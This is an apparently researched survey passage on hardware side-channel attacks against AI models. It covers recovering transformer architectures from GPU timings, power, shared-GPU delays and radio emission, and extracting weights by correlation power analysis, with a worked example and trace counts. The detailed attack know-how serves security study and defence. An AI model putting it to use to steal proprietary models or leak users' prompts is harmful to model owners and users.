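Some memory traffic remains. In the version that *Sawtooth Wavefront Reordering* (2026) examines, the query tiles stay on the chip while the keys and values stream in from memory again for each new group of queries. The total traffic doesn't depend on the number of heads if the tile size is fixed. But according to Dao, programmers choose the tile size partly by head length, so someone who knew the software well might get an indirect clue to the number of heads. The published algorithm also writes one number per token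 and head to memory for use in training, which would reveal the head count to an attacker who could pick out such a small write.

Timing may be the better clue to the number of heads. Every attention score needs an exponential, and GPUs compute exponentials slowly. *FlashAttention-3* reports that an NVIDIA H100's matrix units are 256 times as fast as the units that handle exponentials. With a head length of 128, attention has 512 matrix operations for each exponential, so the exponentials take about half as long as the matrix work. At a head length of 64, they would take equally long. The GPU can do some of both kinds of work at once, so the total time may not show the whole difference. But *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports that the softmax stage becomes the bottleneck as matrix products get faster, so the number of heads may affect running time more on newer GPUs.

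Fused kernels are now normal but not universal. *GatedFWA* (2025) calls FlashAttention the default across modern language-model software. However, PyTorch chooses between FlashAttention, another memory-saving method and a plain implementation, and the Llama 3 example in PyTorch's documentation for *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention* selects the plain one. An attacker would need to know which version the victim runs before inferring anything from the absence of score traffic.

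### Prefill and decode

A convolutional network usually processes an image in one pass, but a language model makes another full pass at each decode step. Each step in Llama 3.2 1B uses practically every weight and takes about 1.24 billion multiplications. At 16 bits per weight, the chip has to read about 2.5 GB of weights for every new token.

Horvath and colleagues could see these passes in the radio emission of an RTX 4090 running this model. They generated between one and five tokens, with 32 inputs processed together, and could tell the number of tokens from the trace. The first token always took longer than the others, which they attributed partly to caching.

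Each decode step takes slightly longer than the last because the model attends to one more token. Each token in the KV cache adds 4,096 multiplications per block, or 65,536 across the model's 16 blocks, so 1,000 cached tokens add about 5% to a step. The steps therefore look nearly alike, and a 100-token answer gives an attacker 1,600 recordings of the same kind of block.

Traces are also easier to compare in decode. TPUXtract relied on inputs of known size, and in prefill the size of every multiplication depends on the length of the prompt. In decode, each text contributes one token at a time regardless of the prompt, so a recording made with one text should roughly match a trace made with another. Prefill also has a quadratic part, since every token attends to all the earlier ones, but in this model the attention scores and the mixing of values don't need as many multiplications as the weight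 matrices until the prompt reaches about 30,000 tokens.

The KV cache provides one more equation. With $L$ blocks, each new token adds

$$2 \times L \times g \times d_k$$

numbers, half of them keys and half values. For Llama 3.2 1B that is 2 × 16 × 8 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, or 32 KB at 16 bits each. The growth alone gives only the product of depth and key-value width, and a model with 32 blocks and a key-value width of 256 would grow just as fast. Once the attacker has counted 16 blocks, the width of 512 follows, but the key projection already gave that number. It is a useful check, and it still doesn't separate 8 heads of length 64 from 4 heads of length 128.

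Memory use may not grow visibly. Hasgeek's *Decoding Llama3*, a guide to Meta's code, shows that the software reserves space at the start for the longest allowed text. An attacker would then have to watch writes to that space instead.

### Batching, quantisation and compilers

Servers usually process several requests together, in a *batch*. A batch of eight needs eight times as many multiplications as a single request, so a small model with a large batch can look like a larger model with a small batch. Horvath and colleagues found that running time rose with batch size, but not in proportion, so an attacker can't correct for batching by dividing the running time by the batch size. Batch size should affect memory traffic less, because the chip can read the weights once for the whole batch.

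*Quantisation* stores weights with fewer bits, so an attacker who sees how many bytes a matrix fills has to guess how many bits each weight uses. A square matrix that fills 2 MB could be 1,024 wide with 16-bit weights or 2,048 wide with 4-bit weights. Precision can also vary within one model. Meta's quantised versions of Llama 3.2 use 4-bit weights inside the blocks and 8-bit weights for the embedding table and the final multiplication. The size ratios between matrices in the same block stay the same under quantisation, so the block's shape is easier to recover than its absolute size.

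Software also merges operations. vLLM combines the query, key and value projections into one matrix and two of the three feed-forward matrices into another, so a block designed with seven weight matrices runs with four. An attacker has to know about the merging to avoid looking for matrices that aren't there. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first merged matrix is 2,048 by 3,072, so the attacker can subtract the model width and halve the rest to get the same key-value width as before, (3,072 − 2,048) / 2 = 512.

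The differences between software packages can be much larger than that. Al Rafi and colleagues counted the GPU programs that three versions of BERT-large launched for the same question-answering task. Hugging Face's PyTorch version launched 687, NVIDIA's PyTorch version launched 987, and NVIDIA's TensorFlow version launched 4,754. In the TensorFlow version, work by an optimising compiler called XLA filled most of the trace, and the 24 repeats were visible only at the beginning and the end. With XLA switched off, the block boundaries were clear again.

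When a model is too large for one GPU, vLLM splits the attention heads among several, so a trace of one GPU shows only its share of the heads. vLLM requires the number of heads to be a multiple of the number of GPUs, so an attacker who knows that a model runs on eight GPUs can at least rule out any candidate with four heads.

### Operations that depend on the text

A plain convolutional network does almost the same work for every image of a given size. The main exception is when the hardware or software skips zeros, which some older attacks exploited. Convolutional networks produce many zeros because a common activation function, ReLU, turns every negative number into zero. Llama 3.2 1B instead uses SiLU, according to Hugging Face's copy of its configuration, and SiLU is zero only when its input is exactly zero. Skipping zeros should therefore reveal much less about this model, although rounding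 to 8 bits would produce some zeros.

Transformers that generate text have other operations that vary with the input, most directly the embedding lookup. A convolutional network reads the whole image in the same order every time, whereas a language model reads the embedding row for the current token. In Llama 3.2 1B, a row holds 2,048 numbers, or 4,096 bytes at 16 bits each. Processor caches usually store data in 64-byte pieces, so each token's row can occupy its own pieces, and anyone who learns which address the chip read learns the token. The prompt-stealing attack by Gao and colleagues is based on this.

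After the final multiplication, the software chooses one token from the vocabulary. Some methods do the same amount of work whatever the scores are, but the work in *nucleus sampling* can vary. This method keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share, such as 90%, and draws one of them. It may keep a single token if that token has nearly all the probability, or thousands if the probability is spread widely. The time and memory this step takes can therefore depend on the text, though it is a tiny part of a decode step's work and may be hard to find in a trace.

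A transformer's running time reveals how much text it reads and writes. The prompt's length determines how long prefill takes, and the model generates tokens until it produces an end token, so the number of decode steps gives the length of the answer. Most image networks take pictures of one fixed size, so their running time carries no such information.

Cache reuse can leak text from one user to another. If two prompts begin with the same words, the server can keep the keys and values from the first and skip that part of prefill for the second. For long prompts, this makes the second answer start noticeably sooner. An attacker who sends a guess and gets a fast reply has some evidence that another user recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

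## Has anyone recovered a transformer's architecture this way?

Researchers have reconstructed the architectures of some transformers they had not measured before, but no published attack seems to have done this for a *decoder-only* model, which writes text one token at a time. Llama and most chatbot models are decoder-only. BERT has only an *encoder*, a stack of blocks that reads a whole text at once. Some models, such as Google's T5, have both, with the encoder reading the input and the decoder writing the output.

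Three research groups each claim to be the first, in some sense, to have stolen a transformer's architecture. Al Rafi and colleagues (2022) used GPU timings, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) used power and temperature readings, and Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, used radio emission. Motta (2026), in the Milan master's thesis *TEXAS*, and Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, instead measured delays on a chip that the attacker shares with the victim.

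| Study | Attacker | Hardware | Transformers tested | Tested on unseen architectures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Rafi and colleagues | Server administrator, or someone with physical access | GTX 1660 Ti laptop, V100 server | BERT and its variant RoBERTa | None reported |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Another customer on the same card, reading telemetry | A40 | 9 custom, 8 public language and 8 public vision models | No |
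| Motta | Ordinary user running a program on the same GPU | RTX 3050, 4070 and 5070 | 13 public models, mostly decoder-only | No |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | User of another partition of the same chip | GH200 | Several known language models | No |
| Xiao and colleagues | Someone with an antenna a few metres away | RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti | BERT variants, random transformers, a vision transformer | Yes |

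The last column separates identification from reconstruction. Like the learned decoders for convolutional networks, a classifier trained on labelled traces is limited by its examples. If it was trained on models with 8, 12, 16 and 32 heads, it will put a model with 20 heads into one of those four groups. A perfect score on new traces of the same models therefore shows only that the attack can identify architectures from its training data. To show reconstruction, researchers have to test the attack on architectures they kept out of that data.

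### Counting blocks from GPU timings

Al Rafi and colleagues used a profiler, which lists every program the GPU runs and how long each one takes. BERT's repeated blocks are visible in this trace, so an attacker can count them by eye without a list of known models. To automate the counting, the researchers plotted each trace as a black-and-white image, with launch time on one axis and running time on the other, and trained a small image-recognition network to predict the number of blocks from it.

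They collected 680 traces and tested on 136 of them. The network found the right number of blocks 90.07% of the time. Two more networks of the same design identified the software framework 99.85% of the time and the company that had released the model 96.30% of the time. The researchers also trained on versions of BERT with other numbers of blocks, but they report no test on a number missing from the training data. The 90.07% therefore measures how well the network recognizes block counts it was trained on, although counting repeats could in principle work for any number of blocks.

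It is easy to recognise which company's software a network uses because each company's software launches a different mix of GPU programs. These differences also make attacks that don't account for them much less accurate. When Al Rafi and colleagues reran DeepSniffer, an earlier attack on convolutional networks, it made 2.6 errors per layer on a network from NVIDIA's PyTorch code and 6.3 on one from Google's TensorFlow code, compared with about 0.09 in its developers' tests.

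The width is harder to infer from timings. The researchers looked at the longest-running program, which took about 0.6 milliseconds in one company's BERT-base and 0.8 in its BERT-large. An attacker could use this difference to tell the two models apart, but would struggle to work out the width of a third, because the program took only a third longer in BERT-large even though its weight matrices are about 1.8 times as large (1,024² against 768² for the attention projections). The attack does not measure the number of heads, but an attacker who has identified the model as BERT-large can look up that it has 16.

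This attacker is also powerful, since someone who can run a profiler on the server can often copy the model file too, unless the owner has encrypted it.

### Recognising models on a shared GPU

Motta's attacker needs no special privileges. Their program repeatedly fetches data through hardware paths that all programs on the GPU share, and times each fetch. One path serves textures, a computer graphics feature. The other copies data from the GPU's main memory into a small, fast memory on the chip. When the victim's model is running, the fetches take longer, and the pattern of delays depends on the model. Motta recorded five million timings on each path for every workload and trained a classifier on the two traces together.

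Only 13 of the 30 models in the thesis are transformers, and five are cryptocurrency-mining algorithms. The thesis reports F1 scores, which combine how often the classifier's answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds. A score of 1 means it made no mistakes. The model-level scores range from 0.63, for three similar convolutional networks and a pair of image-generating diffusion models, to 0.96, for two kinds of recurrent network. The transformers' scores fall between these.

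For transformers on the RTX 4070, the classifier scored 0.89 at distinguishing four families (BERT, GPT-2, Gemma and DeepSeek), 0.82 at distinguishing five Gemma models, and 0.74 at distinguishing three DeepSeek models and one Qwen model. These scores come from later parts of the same recordings used to train the classifier, so scores on a fresh victim would probably be lower. On the other two GPUs, Motta tested only BERT against GPT-2, and the classifier scored 0.98 on the RTX 3050 and 0.81 on the RTX 5070.

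Some of the mistakes may not matter to an attacker who only wants the architecture. Variants of one base model often have the same layers and sizes and differ only in their weights. A classifier that confuses two such models has still found the right architecture.

Motta tried to go beyond identification, but only for convolutional networks. He trained a model to estimate the number of convolutional layers and tested it on DenseNet-121, which has 120 and was not in the training data. The average estimates ranged from about 80 to 107, depending on the images and on whether the network was training or running. This is a rough form of reconstruction, and the thesis includes no test of it on a transformer.

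Nazaraliyev and colleagues attacked a more strongly protected system, NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU in one module. Operators can split the GPU into partitions, each with its own computing units and memory. When a program on the GPU keeps reading the same piece of CPU memory, a hardware counter reaches a limit, and the driver (the software that controls the GPU) moves that piece into the GPU's own memory. The partitions share these counters and the driver. An attacker in one partition can trigger and time these moves, which take longer when the victim's programs keep the driver busy.

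With these delays, the researchers could tell known language models apart with around 90% accuracy. They call this fingerprinting a model's architecture, but it only helps an attacker who already has a fingerprint of the same model to compare against. NVIDIA told them that it doesn't consider the leak a security issue, partly because the information is coarse.

### Power readings and the number of heads

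Chaudhuri and colleagues make the most direct claim to have read a transformer's settings, using an attack called Energon. The attack came from a pattern they call a staircase, which they saw in the power draw of a laptop graphics card, the GTX 1660 Ti, while it ran a small translation model with one encoder block, one decoder block and eight attention heads. The power draw rose by a few watts while the encoder processed the sentence, then climbed in steps to around 20 watts while the decoder generated the translation.

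By their account, each step is one output word. The decoder works on everything it has written so far, so each word takes more computation than the last. This explanation fits a decoder that reprocesses its earlier output every time. With a KV cache, which most language-model software uses, each extra word adds very little work, so the steps should be much flatter. (This is an inference from how the cache works, and they did not test it.)

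They also saw more steps in models with more blocks. By their explanation, the number of steps should depend on the number of words, not the number of blocks. The slow sampling may be the reason. At seven readings a second, the tool could miss any step shorter than about 0.14 seconds. A deeper model spends longer on each word, so more of its steps would last long enough to show up. In that case, the number of visible steps depends on the time per word, and a shallow, wide model could look like a deep, narrow one.

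For the main experiments, they moved to the A40 and recorded power and temperature for two minutes while a model ran continuously, collecting about 840 readings of each. They took 100 traces per model, then trained a classifier on 80 of each model's traces and tested it on the other 20, so every model in the test was also in the training data.

The first set consisted of nine models they had built themselves, with 6 to 48 blocks and 8, 12, 16 or 32 heads. The classifier always found the right number of heads. It then chose the depth from the options that existed for that number of heads, and was right 100% of the time for models with 8 or 32 heads and 96.25% of the time for models with 16. (Only one model had 12 heads, so there was nothing left to choose.)

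The second set consisted of eight public language models from four families. The classifier named the right family 95% of the time in its best run and 89% on average. Half of these models belong to the T5 family, so always answering "T5" would have scored 50%. On eight public vision transformers, the classifier scored 91.25% at best and 84.75% on average. The results were similar when other programs ran on the same card. With a large matrix multiplication in the background, the average for language models was still about 89%.

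Within the T5 family, the classifier again found the number of heads every time. But the four T5 models differ in more than their heads:

| Model | Blocks in encoder / decoder | Heads | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 6 / 6 | 8 | 512 |
| T5-base | 12 / 12 | 12 | 768 |
| T5-large | 24 / 24 | 16 | 1,024 |
| T5-3B | 24 / 24 | 32 | 1,024 |

Each model has a different number of heads, so predicting the number of heads is the same task as recognising the model. The first three models also get deeper and wider as the heads increase, and a larger model draws more power for longer. T5-large and T5-3B have the same depth and width, but T5-3B has a much wider feed-forward step, so it does far more arithmetic per token. The classifier could have scored 100% by sorting the models by size.

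The same problem is even clearer in Meta's three vision models. All have 12 blocks, with 3, 6 and 12 heads at widths of 192, 384 and 768 respectively. Every head has a width of 64, so anyone who can tell the models' widths apart can work out the number of heads without measuring it separately.

The nine custom models are a better test, because some have the same depth and different numbers of heads. But the paper labels them only by depth and heads, not width. If the models with more heads are also wider, as in the public models, the result again reflects size. If they all have the same width, the result would be surprising, because the number of heads then hardly changes the amount of arithmetic. Testing models with the same depth, width and feed-forward size but different numbers of heads would settle the question.

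Chaudhuri and colleagues also argue that transformers leave far more distinctive traces than convolutional networks. Their evidence is that the laptop card drew a steady 27.5 watts or so while running one custom convolutional network. One would expect a steady line at seven readings a second. Xiao and colleagues note that ResNet-101, a fairly deep convolutional network, finishes in around 0.1 seconds on a high-end GPU, so a whole run can fit between two readings. The comparison shows that the transformer ran for longer, but gives little evidence of how distinctive its layers are.

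Motta's results don't support the claim either. On the RTX 3050, his classifier recognised convolutional networks slightly better than transformers (0.94 against 0.86), and on the RTX 5070 it scored 0.93 for both.

### Reconstruction from radio emission

Xiao and colleagues came closest to reconstructing a transformer. Their attack, ModelSpy, needs no program on the victim's machine because it measures the radio waves that parts of a GPU, such as its memory clock, constantly emit. The strength of these waves changes when a model reads and writes memory, so the recorded signal rises and falls with the layers. Liang, Zhan and colleagues had already used this effect in *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022) to recover layers of convolutional networks, and they recorded usable signals from 2 metres away through an office wall, but they did not try transformers.

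ModelSpy runs the trace through a neural network that labels each moment with a type of layer and then estimates the layer's settings. For a transformer layer, these are the number of heads and the hidden size. Training the network takes thousands of labelled examples, and radio traces are slow to label, so the researchers trained it mostly on memory traffic from 2,300 architectures. They recorded this traffic with a profiler on their own machines, and it rises and falls in much the same way as the radio signal. They then fine-tuned the network on radio traces from 260 other architectures and tested it on radio traces from 260 that were not in the training data.

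ModelSpy labelled 97.6% of the moments in these traces correctly and got 94.0% of the settings right. Both figures are averages over all the kinds of network in the test, including convolutional and recurrent ones. The results for transformers alone are less detailed:

- Transformer layers had more than 89.6% of their settings right. The paper gives no separate score for the number of heads, so it's unclear whether ModelSpy could read the heads independently of the width.
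- For variants of BERT, the recovered sequence of layers had an average *edit distance* of 0.093. This is the number of layers one would have to insert, delete or replace to get the true sequence, divided by its length, so it amounts to about nine corrections per 100 layers.

The BERT variants were easier to recover than deep convolutional networks. ResNet-50 had an edit distance of 0.15 and ResNet-101 of 0.20, which the researchers attribute to their greater number of layers and their shortcuts. The average over all networks was 0.14. This looks worse than the 97.6% figure because it counts every layer equally, while the 97.6% gives more weight to longer-running layers.

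ModelSpy reconstructed architectures it had not seen in training, but they were combinations of familiar parts. The researchers generated all 2,820 networks by altering known families (AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and BERT) or combining standard layers at random, then split them into training and test sets. They acknowledge that ModelSpy has difficulty with layer types and settings that never appeared in training.

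The 97.6% and 94.0% results come from tests with the antenna 1 metre from the computer. The researchers tested longer distances with one GPU, the RTX 3060 Ti, and 100 architectures. At 5 metres, ModelSpy labelled about 87% of the trace correctly and got about 82% of the settings right. They consider it effective up to 6 metres. At 7 metres, it labelled only 42.3% of the trace correctly. A concrete wall made little difference, lowering the accuracy for settings from 88.4% to 85.7%. The researchers didn't report transformers separately in any of these tests.

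The attacker also needs to know something about the victim's hardware and software. When trained on traces from one generation of card and tested on another, ModelSpy labelled only 70.5% of the trace correctly on average. When trained only on PyTorch and tested on TensorFlow, it got 66.9%. Training on both libraries raised that to 95.0%, so software differences are much less of a problem for an attacker who can prepare for several kinds of software than the timing results of Al Rafi and colleagues might suggest.

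### The missing decoder-only model

None of the five studies reconstructs a previously unseen decoder-only model. Motta's test includes GPT-2, Gemma and DeepSeek models, which are decoder-only, but his classifier only recognises them. The same is true of the attack by Nazaraliyev and colleagues. All the publicly available language models that Chaudhuri and colleagues used have both an encoder and a decoder, and Al Rafi and colleagues tested only encoders.

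Xiao and colleagues show radio traces of Llama and a model they label ChatGPT, with the repeating blocks visible. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so that trace probably comes from a smaller public model. They expect ModelSpy to extend to such models but report no accuracy for them. Horvath and colleagues also recorded the radio emission of Llama 3.2 1B, but they were trying to recover its weights, not its architecture.

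There is no obvious reason why the same attack couldn't work on decoder-only models. Like BERT, they repeat one block, and they run through the blocks again for every token they generate, which gives the attacker more data. ModelSpy's training method could also produce decoder-only examples. But modern decoders have settings that BERT lacks, such as a separate number of key-value heads. If ModelSpy estimates only the heads and hidden size of a transformer layer, it would have to be extended and retrained to recover these settings.

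A convincing test would use a few hundred decoder-only models that vary in depth, width, feed-forward size, and number of heads and key-value heads, keep some combinations out of the training data, and report accuracy for each setting separately. The models would also have to generate text. Xiao and colleagues ran their networks on batches of 64 to 784 inputs, which is very different from one person using a chatbot.

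### What the architecture is worth

If a product is built on a public model, an attacker only has to identify that model to learn its architecture, which is already published. Companies often *fine-tune* a public model, which means training it a little further on their own data, but this may change the weights very little. In the Hugging Face and Meta models that Al Rafi and colleagues examined, fine-tuning changed the weights they compared by less than 0.002, while versions of BERT from different companies differed by around 0.075 to 0.1. An attacker who identifies the right starting model therefore has a close copy of most of the victim's weights.

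They also trained copies on the victim's answers to about 87,600 questions. A copy that started from the right public model matched the victim on 100% of the test questions, and copies that started from other models matched on 90%. But the test had only ten questions, so the difference may be a single answer.

The architecture of a proprietary model is less widely known, but an attacker may not need all of it. Chaudhuri and colleagues built a substitute for a public translation model, using the leaked depth of 6 and the 8 heads. They didn't know the feed-forward width, so they tried 512, 1,024 and 2,048. The choice hardly mattered, as the substitute scored between 93.08 and 93.53 out of 100 on BERTScore, which rates how close a text is in meaning to a reference. They did not try a substitute with the wrong depth or number of heads, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the leaked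 numbers mattered.

Xiao and colleagues made the comparison missing there. They altered images to fool a substitute model, then checked how often the same images fooled the victim. When the victim was a vision transformer that sorted small photographs into ten classes, images made with the reconstructed architecture fooled it 59% of the time, compared with 12 to 20% for images made with convolutional networks.

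The broad type of network seems to account for most of this gain. When the victim was ResNet-101, images made with the much shallower ResNet-34 worked 56% of the time, almost as often as images made with ResNet-101 itself (58%). The study has no similar comparison between transformers of different sizes, so the same may not hold for them. If it does, an attacker who only wants to fool a model could get most of the benefit from knowing that it is a transformer, which they could often guess.

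An architecture is most valuable when only one company uses it, but classifiers trained on public models would probably do worst on such designs. An attacker could still count the blocks and roughly estimate their size, but would have to work out the new parts some other way.

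## Can a transformer's weights be recovered?

No published attack seems to have recovered even one layer of a transformer's weights from the signals a chip gives off. The closest result is a test on Llama 3.2 1B, where the attacker already knew seven weights and searched for the eighth. Attacks on small convolutional networks have gone further, and one recovered an entire first layer. Most of these attacks use correlation power analysis (CPA), and how it works explains much of the difference.

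### Testing a guess against a trace

A chip can't add up thousands of products in one step. It keeps a running sum in a register, a small store inside the processor, and adds new products to it:

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

An attacker who knows the inputs and has already found the earlier weights also knows $s_{j-1}$. The only unknown in the next step is $w_j$, so the attacker can search for one weight at a time instead of guessing them all together.

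To test a guess, the attacker predicts the signal it would cause. Registers hold numbers in binary, and a bit that flips uses more energy than one that stays the same. The *Hamming distance* is the number of bits that differ between the old value and the new one, and the *Hamming weight* is the number of ones in a single value. According to *BarraCUDA*, the Hamming distance usually fits the signal when a chip overwrites a register, and the Hamming weight fits when the chip sends a value from one part of itself to another.

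Suppose a chip multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the products. The attacker has already found the first weight, which is 2, and knows that the second is 1, 2 or 3. When both inputs are 1, the register holds 2 after the first step, or 010 in binary. If the second weight is 3, the new sum is 5, or 101, and all three bits flip. If it is 1, the new sum is 3, or 011, and only one bit flips. The attacker repeats this for four runs with different inputs and records the signal (in arbitrary units) when the register changes:

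| First input | Second input | Register before | Flips if weight is 1 | Flips if weight is 2 | Flips if weight is 3 | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 32 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 21 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 41 |

The right column of predictions should rise and fall with the signal. Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely it does so, on a scale from −1 to 1:

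$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)(t_i-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2 \, \sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted number of flips in run $i$, $t_i$ is the measured signal, and the bars mark averages. The result is −0.63 for a weight of 1, 0.77 for 2 and 0.99 for 3, so the attacker picks 3 and moves on to the next weight.

Four runs are enough here because the example has very little noise. On a real chip, one register causes a tiny part of the signal, so the correlation for the right guess is also tiny, and the attacker may need thousands or millions of traces to detect it. Researchers track progress with the *key rank*, the number of wrong candidates that score higher than the right one, which reaches 0 when the attack has found the weight.

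### Millions of traces from small GPUs

*BarraCUDA* (USENIX Security 2025) was by its own account the first attack to recover weights from a GPU using physical signals. The researchers attacked two small NVIDIA computers made for devices such as cameras and robots. In their threat model, the attacker can open the device and remove its heat sink, knows the network's architecture, and owns an identical device for profiling. The target network was a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image network.

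| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from the first two layers | 316, from the first layer |
| Traces needed | up to 20 million | up to 3 million, 300,000 on average |
| Time to collect traces | 10 days | 1 day |

For the 16-bit weights, the researchers considered only values between −5 and 5, which left about 35,000 candidates. Testing them took around six minutes per weight.

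In the 8-bit attack, one GPU instruction multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds all four products to the running sum at once. The change in the register can therefore depend on four weights, which together have $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible values. The same problem arises in language models. An attacker can avoid it with a *chosen-input* attack, setting three of the four inputs to zero so that only one weight, with 256 possible values, affects the change. The researchers used this method on a dense layer with 784 inputs and 512 outputs, the kind of layer that makes up most of a transformer, and again needed about 300,000 traces on average. All 512 outputs use the same inputs, so the attacker can use the same traces for all of them.

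An attacker has much less control over the inputs to deeper layers, because those inputs are the outputs of earlier layers. The researchers suggested selecting the traces in which the right inputs happen to be zero, but didn't try it. They judged that stealing a whole model was beyond their computing resources, though possible for a well-funded company or state. At six minutes per weight, recovering a million weights would take one GPU more than eleven years, although many GPUs could share the work.

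### Predicting a whole group of threads

Horvath and colleagues attacked the Jetson Orin Nano again in *Kraken*, this time while it used its Tensor Cores, the matrix units on which most large networks run. With a probe at the chip, they recovered all 288 of the 8-bit weights in the first layer of a small two-layer convolutional network.

On this GPU, one Tensor Core instruction multiplies the same weights by 16 different sets of inputs, and a warp (a group of 32 threads) writes the 16 results to registers at about the same time. The researchers therefore predicted the total number of flipped bits:

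$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{16} \text{HD}\left(s^{(i)}_{\text{old}},\, s^{(i)}_{\text{new}}\right)$$

where HD is the Hamming distance. Suppose that the 16 results contribute equally and independently to the signal. A prediction based on one of them can then reach a correlation of at most $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$, even without other noise, while a prediction based on all 16 can reach 1. The number of traces an attacker needs grows roughly with $1/r^2$, so in this idealised case the saving is sixteenfold.

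A convolutional kernel applies the same weights all over the image, so a single trace contains several moments that depend on the same weight. The researchers also ran what they call a *higher-order* attack, in which they added the predictions for two or three such moments, added the corresponding measurements and squared the result, then calculated the correlation as before. In one example with three moments, the right weight reached key rank 0 after about 10,000 traces.

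It isn't clear how many traces *Kraken*'s basic warp attack needed, because the paper gives an average of 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next without explaining the difference. It contrasts the lower figure with the "millions" that *BarraCUDA* required, but that describes *BarraCUDA*'s 16-bit attack better than its 8-bit one, which also averaged 300,000. *Kraken* therefore needed either as many traces as the 8-bit attack or a third as many. Either would be an advance, because its target had a faster clock and more parallel hardware.

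Either way, the attacker had to choose the inputs. Each instruction used four weights from each kernel, and the researchers set three of the four inputs to zero, as in *BarraCUDA*. Recovering all four weights at once would require a 32-bit search, which they expect to take more traces.

### A language model at 100 centimetres

Horvath and colleagues moved to an RTX 4090 graphics card running Llama 3.2 1B for their far-field experiments. They ran two kinds of experiment and tried to recover weights only in the second.

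The first kind was a leakage test. The researchers recorded one set of traces with a weight held fixed and another with the weight changed at random. At each moment in the trace, they then compared the two averages using Welch's *t*-statistic:

$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1/n_1 + v_2/n_2}}$$

where $m$ is the average signal, $v$ its variance and $n$ the number of traces in each set. By convention, as Alhalawani and colleagues explain, a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as detectable leakage. Horvath and colleagues found such leakage with 300,000 traces when they varied the first weight of the query matrix in the first layer, and again when they varied the first weight of the key matrix. They recorded the second set 25 cm from the chip, with no glass in between.

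This shows that the signal depends on the weight, but it doesn't reveal the weight's value. An attacker also couldn't run the test on a victim's machine, because it requires changing the weight at will.

In the second kind of experiment, the researchers placed an antenna 100 cm from the chip, behind glass, and tried CPA. They assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven weights in a group of eight and had to find only the last, which left 5,106 candidates. They used 4,000 different inputs and averaged 500 recordings of each, for a total of 2 million traces. They did this for one weight in each of the three matrices that produce queries, keys and values:

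| Matrix | Final key rank of the eighth weight |
|---|---|
| Query | 0 |
| Key | 4 |
| Value | 11 |

The attack found one of the three weights. For the other two, four and eleven wrong candidates scored higher than the right one. These ranks are very unlikely to be luck, since a random ordering would put the right candidate in the top twelve only about once in 425 tries. But the researchers present them as examples and give no success rate over a larger number of weights. They got better results with 1 million traces at 25 cm and no glass than with 2 million at 100 cm.

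They say the attack is not yet practical, and a metal shield would probably stop it. It is also uncertain whether 100 cm counts as far field. They calculated that the far field begins about 1 cm away, assuming only the chip radiates, but acknowledge that other parts may radiate too. If the whole card, about 30 cm long, were the source, the same formula would put the boundary at about 1.5 metres.

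### Why the other seven weights matter

The researchers assumed that seven weights were already known because, on the RTX 4090, each value that this model's matrix multiplications write to a register is the sum of eight products. An attacker who knows none of the weights has to guess eight 16-bit weights together, or 128 bits.

Horvath and colleagues show how to reduce this by splitting the sum in two:

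$$s = w_8 x_8 + (w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_7 x_7)$$

If the attacker can vary $x_8$ while the other seven inputs stay the same, the part in brackets is an unknown constant. The register holds 32 bits, so the constant has at most $2^{32}$ possible values. The attacker guesses the constant and $w_8$ together. The first-layer weights fall in a limited range, so $w_8$ has 5,106 candidates, or 12.3 bits. This brings the total to about 44 bits.

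(The range they state, magnitudes from $10^{-10}$ to 1, contains about 8,500 numbers in the model's 16-bit format, which would make it 45 bits. The figure of 5,106 fits a lower limit of $10^{-6}$.)

That is still about 18 trillion combinations for each weight. As the attacker finds more weights in the group, more of the sum becomes known, until only the last weight's 5,106 candidates remain. The far-field test covered only this last and easiest step.

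The attacker also can't choose a language model's inputs as freely as the method requires. An attacker can send an image network any pixel values, including zeros, but can send a language model only tokens, and each token's row in the embedding table is fixed. Switching tokens changes all eight inputs together, so the attacker can't vary one while holding the other seven constant. Horvath and colleagues conclude that chosen-input attacks will not work against language models. They suggest two ways around this, both of which need close access to the chip. One is to target the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, although the order of the steps there is unclear. The other is to use a laser to force part of the calculation to a constant value.

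Recovering the numbers that pass through a model with known weights has proved easier than recovering the weights. Alhalawani and colleagues did this using the radio emission of a Raspberry Pi.

### Small changes to a public model

Horvath and colleagues have a smaller target in mind, the LoRA weights of an adapted public model. As *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) explains, LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns an update that is the product of two thin matrices:

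$$\Delta W = BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, is much smaller than $d$ or $k$.

The query matrix in Llama 3.2 1B has about 4.2 million weights, but a rank-8 update to it has only (2,048 + 2,048) × 8 = 32,768 numbers. If a company adapted the query and value matrices in all 16 blocks this way, its secret would be about 850,000 numbers, or 0.07% of the model. At *BarraCUDA*'s speed of six minutes per weight, recovering them would take almost ten years on one GPU, or about five weeks on 100 GPUs. This estimate assumes that the attacker can search for one number at a time, which the RTX 4090's sums of eight don't allow.

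No one has yet demonstrated stealing a LoRA update by physical measurement. The weights in the far-field test belong to the public model.

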